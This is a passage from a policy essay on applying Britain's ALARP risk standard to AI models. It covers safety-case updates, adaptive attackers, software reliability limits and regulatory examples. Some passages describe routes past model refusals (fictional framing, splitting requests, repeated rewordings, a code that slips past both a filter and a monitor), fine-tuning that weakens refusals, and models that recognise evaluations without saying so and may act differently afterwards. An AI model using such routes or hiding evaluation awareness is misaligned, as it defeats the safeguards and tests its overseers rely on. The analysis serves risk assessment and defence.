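A fresh judgement is due whenever something relevant changes. More specifically, the *Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* require an employer to review its risk assessment if it has reason to suspect the assessment is no longer valid, or if there has been a significant change. The employer first decides whether either condition applies, and an inspector may disagree later, perhaps only after an accident.

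For a factory, a significant change might be a new machine or a different chemical. A developer that alters its system prompt or tools three times a week makes about 150 changes a year. If it gave each one a review on the scale of METR's study, it would need about 90 full-time reviewers:

2.5 people × 11 weeks × 150 changes = 4,125 weeks of work

4,125 ÷ 46 working weeks a year = about 90 people

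No sensible regulator would require a new assessment for a change in the model's tone of voice. The developer therefore has to decide which changes need one, and the continuing duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable gives it no method for deciding. The developer could easily class a change as minor to avoid delaying a release.

HSE's allowance for the cost of altering existing plants applies less well to new AI models, because a new model is closer to a new plant, which HSE expects to meet current good practice from the start. A developer that called each new model an update to an old one could claim the more lenient treatment indefinitely.

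### Safety cases that update from monitoring data

Researchers have tried to make reassessment less work by connecting a safety case to current data. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a "dynamic safety case management system", drawing on work in self-driving vehicles. Developers would write the safety argument in a form that software can check and attach measurable indicators to its important claims. When an indicator passes its limit, the software would identify the claims that may no longer hold, and people would revise the argument.

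Lee and colleagues build on this approach. In their design, each round of development or testing updates the safety case, and a registry keeps the earlier versions so that auditors can trace what changed. Government bodies or accredited outsiders would check the evidence and confirm that the safeguards still work. This design at least specifies who would do the checking, but these checkers would need access to the developer's data and enough staff to keep up with the updates.

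An indicator must also be sensitive enough to detect a change. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a filter misses no more than 2 in 1,000 requests for help with weapons. Each week, staff send the filter 1,000 disguised test requests, and an alarm sounds if it misses at least five. If the filter misses exactly 2 in 1,000, false alarms occur in about 5% of weeks. If its miss rate doubles, each weekly test has only a 37% chance of raising the alarm. With 10,000 test requests a week and an alarm threshold of 30 misses, the chance of detecting the doubling rises above 95%, and false alarms fall to about 2% of weeks.

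So monitoring can work well for failures that staff can produce on demand. But, as with the earlier estimate of attacks, it provides little evidence of how many attackers would succeed once past the filter.

A developer that reassessed its model only after an alarm would be following the target-risk reading of the duty, because the invention of a cheap new safeguard would not trigger an alarm. To satisfy ALARP, the developer would also have to track which safeguards are available and what they cost.

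### Change plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has another way to deal with frequent updates. Since a 2022 change in the law, it has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. It can then make those changes without a new application.

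For example, a company with software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The plan could require the software to keep finding at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test images. The FDA would review the plan once, and the company would check each update against it. The company could not release an update under the plan if it failed the test, and a new use, such as detecting tumours, would need a fresh application.

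This solves the problem of sorting minor changes from major ones, which the continuing duty leaves open, because the regulator agrees in advance which changes are minor. It works best for a device with a narrow purpose and a clear measure of success. A general-purpose model has neither, but a developer could still write plans for some kinds of change. Under such a plan, the developer might add any tool that only reads public web pages if the model passes a set of tests, but would need a new assessment to add a tool that can spend money or run code on other people's computers.

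Buhl and colleagues sketch something similar for a whole model. Their example safety case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and for further training with up to 10% of the computing power used in pretraining. Once either limit is reached, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

If these improvements came twice as fast as expected, the one-year allowance would run out in six months. METR's estimate doesn't show that this has happened, because it concerns new models, not better use of an old one. Still, a developer would do better to base the trigger on test results than on elapsed time.

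The allowance for training has a different weakness, because a small amount of training can change how a model behaves. The model in the sketch has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and its pretraining took 10²⁶ calculations. The trigger is therefore 10²⁵. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations for each parameter and each token, a word or part of a word. If a customer fine-tunes the model on a million tokens, that comes to

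6 × 10¹² × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations

This is less than a millionth of the trigger, but it might be enough to weaken the model's refusals. Buhl and colleagues meant the allowance to cover gains in ability, and they record the safeguards separately in the scope. A plan for customers' fine-tuning would need its own trigger, such as a refusal test on every fine-tuned copy before the customer can use it.

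Nuclear regulation has a comparable shortcut for building the same reactor more than once. If the overall risk is low and the operator makes a suitable case, ONR can accept an existing plant as the template for the next without reopening most of the ALARP arguments. The operator must still account for what it has learned and for differences between the sites. A new AI model could not qualify so easily, because its developer builds it to do things the previous one could not.

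In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had judged the risk that the two models would sabotage people's work to be very low but not negligible. A model outside the scope would need a new argument. METR could criticise the scope but, unlike ONR, had no power to delay a release until someone had assessed the new model.

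## Adversaries who adapt to safeguards

The risk from a model can also change because people who want to misuse it respond to its safeguards. If a developer blocks one way of getting dangerous help from the model, those people may try another. There is no such response with accidents, so reinforcing one pipe in a chemical plant does not make the pipe beside it more likely to burst. An ALARP calculation that ignores how people respond to a safeguard can give the wrong value for it.

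### Two routes past a model's refusals

Suppose ten people a year try to misuse a model, and each success causes £1 million of harm. They can present the request as fiction (route A), which works 40% of the time, or split it into harmless-looking questions (route B), which works 30% of the time. They know which route is better, so they all choose A. The yearly harm is

10 × 40% × £1,000,000 = £4,000,000

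A filter for fictional requests would cut route A's success rate to 10%. An assessor who assumed that attackers wouldn't change their methods would expect the annual harm to fall from £4 million to £1 million, and would value the filter at £3 million a year. But the attackers would switch to route B, which still works 30% of the time. The harm would then fall only to £3 million, so the filter is worth £1 million a year.

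A second filter could cut route B's success rate to 10%. The table shows what each combination is worth, with a disproportion factor of 10.

| Filters in place | Best route for attackers | Yearly harm | Yearly benefit | Most the developer must spend each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A (40%) | £4 million | – | – |
| Route A only | B (30%) | £3 million | £1 million | £10 million |
| Route B only | A (40%) | £4 million | £0 | £0 |
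| Both | Either (10%) | £1 million | £3 million | £30 million |

The filter on route B is worth nothing alone because nobody uses that route while route A is open, but the two filters together are worth £3 million, three times the sum of their separate values. The disproportion factor cannot correct the zero value given to the route B filter, because multiplying zero by ten still gives zero.

If each filter costs £12 million a year, a developer that judges them separately may decline both. But together they cost £24 million, which is below the £30 million limit, so ALARP requires both. Conversely, if only the route A filter were available and it cost £20 million, an assessor who ignored attackers switching routes would call it compulsory, although the real limit is £10 million. Judging complete designs, as Menon and colleagues recommend, avoids both mistakes if the assessor also predicts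 where attackers will go.

The example assumes that every attacker switches at once. If only a share *s* of them switch, the filter on route A is worth £3 million minus *s* × £2 million, or £2 million if half of them do. Some attackers will not know about route B or will lack the patience for it. Others may give up, which makes safeguards more valuable. If five of the ten attackers gave up once both filters were in place, the harm would fall to £500,000 and the two filters together would be worth £3.5 million. The developer could estimate these shares from its records after installing the filters, but it needs them earlier, when deciding whether to buy the filters.

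### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

American analysts faced the same problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the new Department of Homeland Security had to decide which infrastructure to protect. The national laboratories proposed probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers had developed for reactor accidents. Several of the resulting schemes scored each target with the formula

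risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. An ALARP calculation for AI misuse has much the same form.

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, argues that the formula can be a poor guide to where money would reduce risk most. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), by Cox and Gerald Brown, of the Naval Postgraduate School, restates one of the objections, that the formula omits correlations between its terms and that these can reverse its ranking of targets.

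Suppose two AI products each face a 10% yearly chance of an attack that would cause £10 million of harm if it succeeded. Staff watch the first product for half of each day and stop every attack they see. An automatic monitor watches the second all day but stops only 20% of attacks. An assessor would put the first product's vulnerability at 50% and its risk at £500,000 a year, against £800,000 for the second. If attackers learn the staff's hours, they will strike only when nobody is watching. The first product's risk is then £1 million a year, so it should have been ranked as the riskier of the two.

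A filter's low failure rate can also mislead when attackers can keep trying. If a filter misses 1 in 1,000 test requests, an attacker who tries 1,000 different wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it, assuming each has the same independent chance. If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 1%. The developer therefore needs to know both how often the filter fails and how many attempts an attacker can make, including from new accounts.

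Cox instead proposes a two-level model, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence with the best result for the defender. The table of filters above is a small model of this kind.

### When attackers know more than the defender

Predicting the best response is harder if attackers have information that the defender lacks. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which an attacker can carry out only one of two plans, such as attacks on two different ports. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%. A successful attack on an undefended port kills 1 million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts deaths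 at either to 200,000.

Plan B looks better for the attacker, so the defender might put everything into stopping it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will. Otherwise the attacker turns to plan A, which still has a 30% chance of success. The expected number of lives saved is

protecting against B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

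protecting against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Spreading the protection is better, although both sides began with the same estimates. People can research an AI model in much the same way, by experimenting with it before they try anything serious.

Brown and Cox also suggest that better-informed attackers can be less of a threat, because they drop plans that they discover will fail. If the attacker can research both plans, the chance of any attack falls from 100% to 72%. But every attack that goes ahead will now succeed, so the chance of a successful attack rises to 72%, from 60% when the attacker had to gamble on plan B. Persuading attackers that a defence works may deter them, but helping them find its gaps will not. A developer could reasonably announce that it monitors for misuse and closes accounts without explaining how its monitor works.

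Records of past attacks can also mislead the defender. In another of their invented examples, the defender knows only the totals in the bottom row of this table.

| Attackers | Plan A successes | Plan B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both skilled and unskilled attackers succeed more often with plan B. Plan A's overall success rate is about four times as high only because most of the skilled attackers have chosen it so far. The defender goes by the overall rates and strengthens the defences against plan A. If all of plan A's users then moved to plan B and succeeded at the rates shown, the safeguard would have raised their successes from 505 to about 919.

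The 91% figure comes from only 11 attacks, and an invented example cannot show how often this happens. But an AI developer's misuse records have the same weakness. If most skilled attackers currently use one route, the records will make the other routes look safer than they are.

Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across everything attackers might plausibly know. They also favour resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage when an attack succeeds. In the two-route example, a measure that halved the harm from each success would be worth £2 million a year whichever route people used, twice as much as the filter on route A alone. But many such measures are outside a developer's control. Faster vaccine production would limit the harm from a biological attack, but governments and drug companies would have to arrange it.

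### Replies from terrorism risk analysis

Brown and Cox were responding to a 2010 paper by Barry Ezell and colleagues, who defended the formula as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk and argued that every probability, whether it concerns a terrorist or an earthquake, depends on what the assessor currently knows. In a later letter, Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work at national scale.

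Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot account for knowledge that only the terrorists have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample does not show that their own methods work better in practice. Those methods also need estimates of how likely each attack is to succeed, and assumptions about what attackers want.

The formula can give the right answer in the two-route example if the assessor updates the threat after the developer installs the filter on route A, lowering it to zero on that route and raising it to ten attempts a year on route B. The error comes from leaving the threat unchanged. ALARP can therefore handle adaptive attackers, but the assessor has to estimate how they will respond to each set of safeguards, which is harder than estimating how often a pump fails.

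Experts may not be able to do this well. Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, which found that expert judgements about such events tended to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to an American system for predicting international crises that had a target of 80% accuracy, but an evaluation of that system found that crude models could almost reach the target from past events and facts such as population size. A model that only projected the past forward would miss every new conflict. Similarly, a developer that predicted each year that there would be no serious misuse might have an excellent record until the first attack.

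Others think terrorism should face the same tests as ordinary hazards. An article that the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* calculates that terrorist deaths in the United States and Canada would have to rise 35-fold to reach a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 per person. The article treats that level of risk as bordering on unacceptable, which is ten times stricter than HSE's upper limit for the public. It concludes that terrorism outside war zones does not justify a substantial increase in spending.

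The historical death rate is a useful check on spending driven by fear. But it partly reflects the safeguards already in place, so it cannot show what would happen without them. It is also a poor guide to new methods of attack, including any that a more capable AI model makes possible.

### Reasonable practicability and deliberate attack

Parliament has nevertheless applied the reasonable practicability standard to terrorism. Under section 5 of the *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025*, whoever controls a public venue where 200 or more people may gather must have appropriate procedures for protecting them in an attack, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The procedures cover evacuation, shelter, locking the venue down and telling people what is happening. Section 6 requires further measures, such as monitoring and physical security, to the same standard at larger venues and at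 events with controlled entry where 800 or more people may attend.

The Act is commonly called Martyn's Law after Martyn Hett, who died with 21 others when a terrorist attacked Manchester Arena in 2017. According to the Act's explanatory notes, no existing law required people to consider the risk of terrorism across this range of premises. The Act received Royal Assent on 3 April 2025, but sections 5 and 6 are not yet in force. The Security Industry Authority (SIA), which will enforce them, expects them to take effect in spring 2027.

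The Home Office's statutory guidance (2026) assumes that an attack might happen anywhere, so a venue's duties do not depend on how likely terrorists are to choose it. This avoids the estimate that Brown and Cox consider least reliable. Without that estimate, the guidance relies on proportionality to limit spending. A venue weighs the protection a measure offers against its cost, time and difficulty, and may consider what it can afford.

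In one of the Home Office's examples, a hotel cannot afford blast-resistant glass, so it plans to install it during a later refurbishment and takes other precautions in the meantime. HSE would not accept that reasoning in an ordinary ALARP case, because it treats ability to pay as irrelevant. The same statutory words can therefore set a more lenient test for a small venue. An AI company with large revenues would benefit much less from this leniency.

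In another example, a rugby club worries that someone could drive into the queue at its ticket booths. Permanent bollards would require a substantial loan, so the club looks for an alternative and moves the entrance to the back of the ground, where a single removable bollard can block the road.

The guidance also tells larger venues to judge their measures as a whole system. Searching bags at the main entrance achieves little if people can walk in through another door without a search. A developer that filters only one route has the same problem.

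The Act shows that Parliament considers the standard usable against people who choose their targets. Nobody has had to comply with those duties yet, so there is no evidence from the Act that the standard works. The Act also covers places and events, not software.

In a statement of its regulatory approach, HSE says that where the use of AI affects health and safety at work, employers must assess the risk and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable, and that this "should include addressing cyber security threats". A warehouse operator would therefore have to consider robots being hacked as well as breaking down. HSE does not explain how the operator should estimate what hackers will do after the defences improve. Misuse of a public model at home is also further from HSE's usual work.

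### Safety cases and security cases

Engineers have traditionally covered accidents in safety cases and attacks in separate security cases. Feakins and colleagues point out that the two fields have stayed apart despite efforts to integrate them, and think a recent proposal for a "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers. They cite a study by Alexander and colleagues that found significant differences between safety and traditional security, and practical difficulties in adapting safety cases to security. But a developer worried about misuse needs both kinds of expertise, because misuse is deliberate and may kill or injure people.

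Safeguards that back each other up can be less reliable against an attacker than against accidental failures. In HSE's reactor example, the pumps and the shutdown system hardly ever fail together unless a single event disables both. An attacker can make safeguards fail together by finding a weakness they share. Suppose a filter misses 1 in 100 dangerous requests, and a separate monitor misses 1 in 100 dangerous answers. If their failures are independent, both will miss only 1 in 10,000 dangerous exchanges. But someone who discovers that neither can read a particular code could use it to get past both every time.

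A precaution against accidents can also help an attacker. The Home Office guidance describes a church whose fire plan sends everyone to an assembly point in the open. Terrorists could target that crowd in a second attack, so the church has a separate plan for terrorism in which people scatter.

Robin Bloomfield, one of Menon's co-authors on parts and wholes, has tried to combine the two traditions. In a 2013 paper on "security-informed safety", he and his colleagues examined how security problems could affect an existing safety case, on the premise that an insecure system is not safe. An assessor who applied this approach to the filter and monitor would question the claim that they fail independently and ask for tests in which skilled people try to defeat both at once. Such tests could reveal a shared weakness, but not how many attackers will look for it, so the cost calculation would still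 lack one of its inputs.

### Models that recognise tests

An assessor also needs to know whether a model's behaviour in tests reliably predicts its behaviour in use. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that its tests of models before release suggest several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some models recognise tests, and Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can also deceive people could appear harmless during an evaluation and act differently afterwards. The replays of the July 2026 test raised the same doubt about newer Claude models.

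Tests are weaker evidence of low risk when the model considers that it might be in one. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 tests. If the tests represent normal use, the assessor can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful behaviour is below about 0.3%. But if the model considered that it might be in a test in 960 of them, a cautious assessor might rely on only the other 40, and could then be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%.

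Even those 40 may be unreliable, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. An assessor who used the 0.3% figure in an ALARP calculation could therefore undervalue a safeguard against that behaviour by a factor of more than 20.

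## Experience with software and autonomous systems

Engineers had trouble estimating software failure rates long before AI models could recognise tests. Operating records provide the failure rates that an ALARP assessment needs for pumps and valves, but they are much less useful for software, which fails for different reasons.

### Faults that do not wear out

A pump fails when its bearings wear or a seal corrodes. Pumps of the same type wear at similar rates, so the records of old ones help predict how long a new one will last. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), points out that software does not wear out. A design fault is in the program from the start and stays until somebody fixes it.

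Software failures still look random, because nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will arrive. If each input has a chance *p* of triggering one, the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer that handles 10 inputs a second for 10 hours, or 360,000 inputs. To keep the chance of a failure during the flight below 1 in a billion, the chance of failure on each input, *p*, has to be less than about 3 in a million billion.

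The formula assumes that *p* is constant. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) argues that this assumption is usually wrong. Suppose a program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will work for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020. The statistics would have looked excellent the day before. A language model's behaviour can likewise depend on what came earlier in a conversation, so thousands of short tests may reveal little about long conversations.

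### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

Regulators commonly require that catastrophic failures in a civil aircraft's critical systems occur less than once in a billion hours. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), even this limit leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

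Littlewood and Strigini asked how much testing would justify confidence in such a figure. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for *T* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

After running for 1,000 hours without failing, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

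Butler and Finelli's target was ten times stricter, at one failure in a billion 10-hour flights. They calculated that testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average. Ten copies tested together would take 114,000 years, and 10,000 would take 114.

AI companies can run far more copies of a system than an aircraft manufacturer can. With ten million running at once, the same arithmetic gives about six weeks. But Daniels and Tudor observe that a million one-hour runs do not show what happens in the second hour. Somebody also has to recognise each failure, which is easy when a program crashes and much harder when a model gives subtly dangerous advice. A developer that changes the model may have to start the count again.

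Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini analysed tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time between failures rose only 3.6-fold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. A repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

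Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose each of three versions fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, two or more would fail together on only about 3 inputs in 100 million, which is over 3,000 times better than a single version. But in a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separately written programs failed together much more often than independence would predict. A later analysis of their data found that majority voting among three versions improved reliability by a factor of 5 to 9, which is useful but far below 3,000. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult to handle, so all the versions tend to fail on them. A developer that uses one AI model to check another should expect the same problem, especially if both learned from similar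 data.

Mathematical proof can reduce the testing needed, because it covers every input at once. But a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Engineers can formally describe a rule such as "never open both valves together", but nobody has a comparable description of what makes advice harmless.

A developer's history of safe releases is also weak evidence that its next model will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an assessor with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models, the chance that the eleventh is safe would be 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance that it is not. The calculation assumes that the models are similar, which is optimistic when each is more capable than the last.

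These results show that ordinary testing before release cannot measure very small failure rates, but they do not rule out ALARP for software. If a fault could cost only £10,000, a developer can tolerate a much higher failure rate, and a few months of testing may be enough to measure it.

### Integrity levels in place of measured risk

Industrial engineers needed a way to build safety software without testing it for thousands of years. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. Engineers assign each safety function a level based on how reliable it must be, and the level determines how rigorously they should design, review and test it.

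The table's figures are for systems in continuous use and come from the standard, as reproduced by Daniels and Tudor. The last column converts the failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence into years of running a single copy.

| Integrity level | Dangerous failures | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million hours | About 340 years |
| 2 | Between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million hours | About 3,400 years |
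| 3 | Between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million hours | About 34,000 years |
| 4 | Between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1 billion hours | About 340,000 years |

In practice, a team that claims level 3 for new software mostly relies on having followed the methods for level 3, which may or may not produce the failure rate in the table. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) called it "astonishing" that the standard's users still could not agree whether they did. They accepted that stricter methods for more critical software were reasonable in principle, but found little hard evidence of how well the methods worked, because the industry had not collected it. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred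 times stricter than the equivalent requirement for Sizewell B.

Daniels and Tudor make the opposite objection. They think software should not have a failure rate at all, and that statistical methods make it look more reliable than it is. The aviation software standard DO-178C is closer to their view because it does not let engineers convert a software level into a failure rate for use in a safety assessment. Littlewood and Strigini reply that uncertainty remains whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that people who disagree about methods need a way to compare results.

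This dispute matters for ALARP because the cost test needs the difference that a better method would make. Suppose a dangerous software failure would cost £40 million, and a company is considering whether to move from level 2 to level 3. Taking the highest failure rate allowed at each level, the move would cut the rate from 1 in 1 million hours to 1 in 10 million. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the benefit is

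(1/1,000,000 − 1/10,000,000) × 8,760 × £40,000,000 = about £315,000

With a disproportion factor of 10, the company must spend up to £3.15 million a year. But if the stricter methods reduce failures by only a tenth, the benefit is £35,000 and the limit is £350,000. The company would have to fund a programme costing £1 million a year under the first estimate but not the second, and it cannot tell from the integrity level which estimate is right.

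The strongest evidence for relying on good methods comes from aircraft. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft has had an accident because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. Engineers achieved this mainly through code reviews, automated code analysis, and testing. The serious mistakes were in deciding what the software should do. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. So an industry can achieve very high reliability without being able to measure it in advance, but aviation needed decades of experience with software that people could read line by line.

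### A weld classifier under ALARP

One advantage of machine learning over older safety software is that developers can often measure its errors on a set of test examples. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) uses such measurements in an ALARP assessment. Three of its five authors list HSE as an affiliation.

Their example is a neural network that sorts X-ray images of welds into four categories: no defect, cracking, porosity (small gas pockets) and lack of penetration, where the weld metal does not reach far enough into the joint. It classified 231 of 246 test images correctly. It classed 2 of the 64 cracked welds and 7 of the 45 porous ones as sound, but correctly identified all 60 welds that lacked penetration.

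Di Francesco and colleagues then put a price on each outcome. An inspector costs £350 per image, and repairs cost between £500 and £3,000. They assume that an unrepaired lack of penetration leads to a failure that costs £97,500 on average, and that the cost is half that for a crack and a tenth for porosity. They define a model's risk as the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. The table gives the resulting cost per image for three strategies. In the last one, an inspector checks an image only when the classifier reports cracking or lack of penetration.

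| True condition of the weld | Inspector checks everything | Classifier alone | Classifier with selective checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The inspector is cheapest for welds with any kind of defect, because missing a defect is so expensive. Selective checking is cheapest for sound welds, so the best strategy for a whole project depends on the proportion of welds that are sound. If the three defects are equally common, selective checking becomes the cheapest strategy once about 84.5% of welds are sound.

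In testing, the classifier missed none of the 60 welds that lacked penetration, but assuming a miss rate of zero would be too optimistic. Di Francesco and colleagues therefore start by treating the classifier's four possible answers as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary image for each answer. This gives a 1 in 64 chance that the classifier will call such a weld sound, which adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each one.

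Di Francesco and colleagues also use value of information to calculate how much further testing is worth. This value is the expected cost of the best choice now, minus the expected cost if the company could learn the classifier's true error rates before choosing. For 100 images of welds that lack penetration, perfect information would be worth up to £5,107. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because selective checking would remain the best choice. They conclude that the model's risk is ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth.

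That is an ordinary cost-benefit rule. It omits the gross disproportion that British law requires, which can change the decision. If 50 of 1,000 welds are cracked, the table's figures give a cost of £400,000 for checking every weld by hand and about £214,000 for selective checking, so the method favours selective checking. About £108,000 of that is the expected cost of failures from missed cracks. Checking every weld by hand would avoid those failures but add about £294,000 in inspections and repairs. If the cost of failures is treated as safety harm, a disproportion factor of 3 requires the company to spend up to about £323,000 more to avoid it, so it must check every weld by hand.

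The £5,107 is also an odd measure of safety. Di Francesco and colleagues assume that inspectors never make mistakes, so a company that checks these welds by hand already catches every defect. More testing could save money by showing the classifier is good enough to replace the inspector, which on their figures means missing fewer than about 1 in 270 defects, but it could not make the welds safer. They accept that perfect inspectors are unrealistic and say the method works equally well with realistic error rates. With those rates, testing might improve safety too.

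The calculation depends on a complete list of categories, a known cost for every mistake, and test images that resemble the welds on site. Even for welds, the list is incomplete. Di Francesco and colleagues mention that pressure vessels must never have a defect called lack of fusion, but the classifier has no category for it. It would have to put such a weld in one of its four categories, and the 246 test images cannot show how often it would choose "no defect".

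A frontier model is much further from meeting those conditions. Its answers do not fall into four categories, the harm from a bad answer depends on what somebody does with it, and users keep finding new things to ask. The method could still work for a narrow part of the system, such as a filter that labels requests as permitted or forbidden, although requests from people trying to get past the filter will not resemble a random sample of test requests.

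### Military systems

Britain's armed forces have applied ALARP to complex equipment for years. The Ministry of Defence's *ALARP in a Military Equipment Capability Context* (2013) explains that the Defence Secretary wanted policy to match the statutory duty, which the ministry interprets as ALARP. The ministry adapted the test because withdrawing a weapon or a protective system can endanger people.

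Suppose a defensive system has an unacceptable fault that will take two years to fix. The ministry may declare the risk ALARP with only a temporary safeguard if the safeguard makes the risk tolerable, the forces have a closely defined need for the system, and the ministry has a funded plan for the permanent fix. If the ministry misses the deadline for that fix, particularly to save money, the risk is no longer ALARP.

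An AI developer could make a similar argument for keeping a flawed model in service because hospitals or security teams depend on it. The ministry's conditions would make that argument harder to abuse, because the developer would have to name the essential use, restrict the model to it, and pay for a proper repair by a fixed date.

Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, commissioned safety case templates from the consultancy Adelard for autonomous systems that use machine learning. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) assumed that British regulations and some defence requirements would apply, so a team using the templates has to satisfy the ALARP duty. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, sensors that use machine learning, and changes to the system over time. Another template describes a safety monitor with separate guards for the system's surroundings, condition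 and behaviour.

Each template also includes "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be wrong. For a claim that a drone's camera reliably detects people, a defeater might be that nobody tested it in snow. The team must answer the objection or record any remaining doubt. This is a practical response to confirmation bias, since the team has to write down the arguments against its own safety case. But the team can answer only the objections that somebody has thought of, and it must still estimate for itself what each safeguard is worth.

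### Self-driving vehicles

Britain chose to compare self-driving cars with human drivers rather than rely on ALARP. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the Transport Secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for better road safety overall.

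The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains how the government arrived at this test. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. The people they consulted agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed on how much safer. The commissions left the choice to ministers. When the government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

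A careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The department decided against a higher standard because nobody had defined one and it could delay vehicles that might save lives. The department also wanted to match a new United Nations regulation that uses the same benchmark.

The department rejected a numerical target because it would need too much data, the reason Butler and Finelli gave in 1993. It cites research by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, in which its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. That is good evidence about injuries but not about deaths. There is a little over one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence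 that its death rate was below average. British trials will be much smaller for some time. The draft therefore describes behaviour that examiners can test, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to bad weather.

The human benchmark has a clear advantage over ALARP because a car that drives worse than a careful person fails, however expensive it would be to improve, and nobody has to put a price on a life or choose a disproportion factor. But a car can pass even when a cheap improvement is available. Suppose 10,000 cars just meet the benchmark and together kill one person a year, and a £50 sensor in each car would halve the risk for five years. The sensors would cost £500,000 and prevent 2.5 deaths, worth £2.5 million at HSE's 2001 figure. ALARP would therefore require a safety improvement that the benchmark alone would not. Under the draft principles, vehicles should also seek to minimise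 risk to all road users, which partly addresses this problem.

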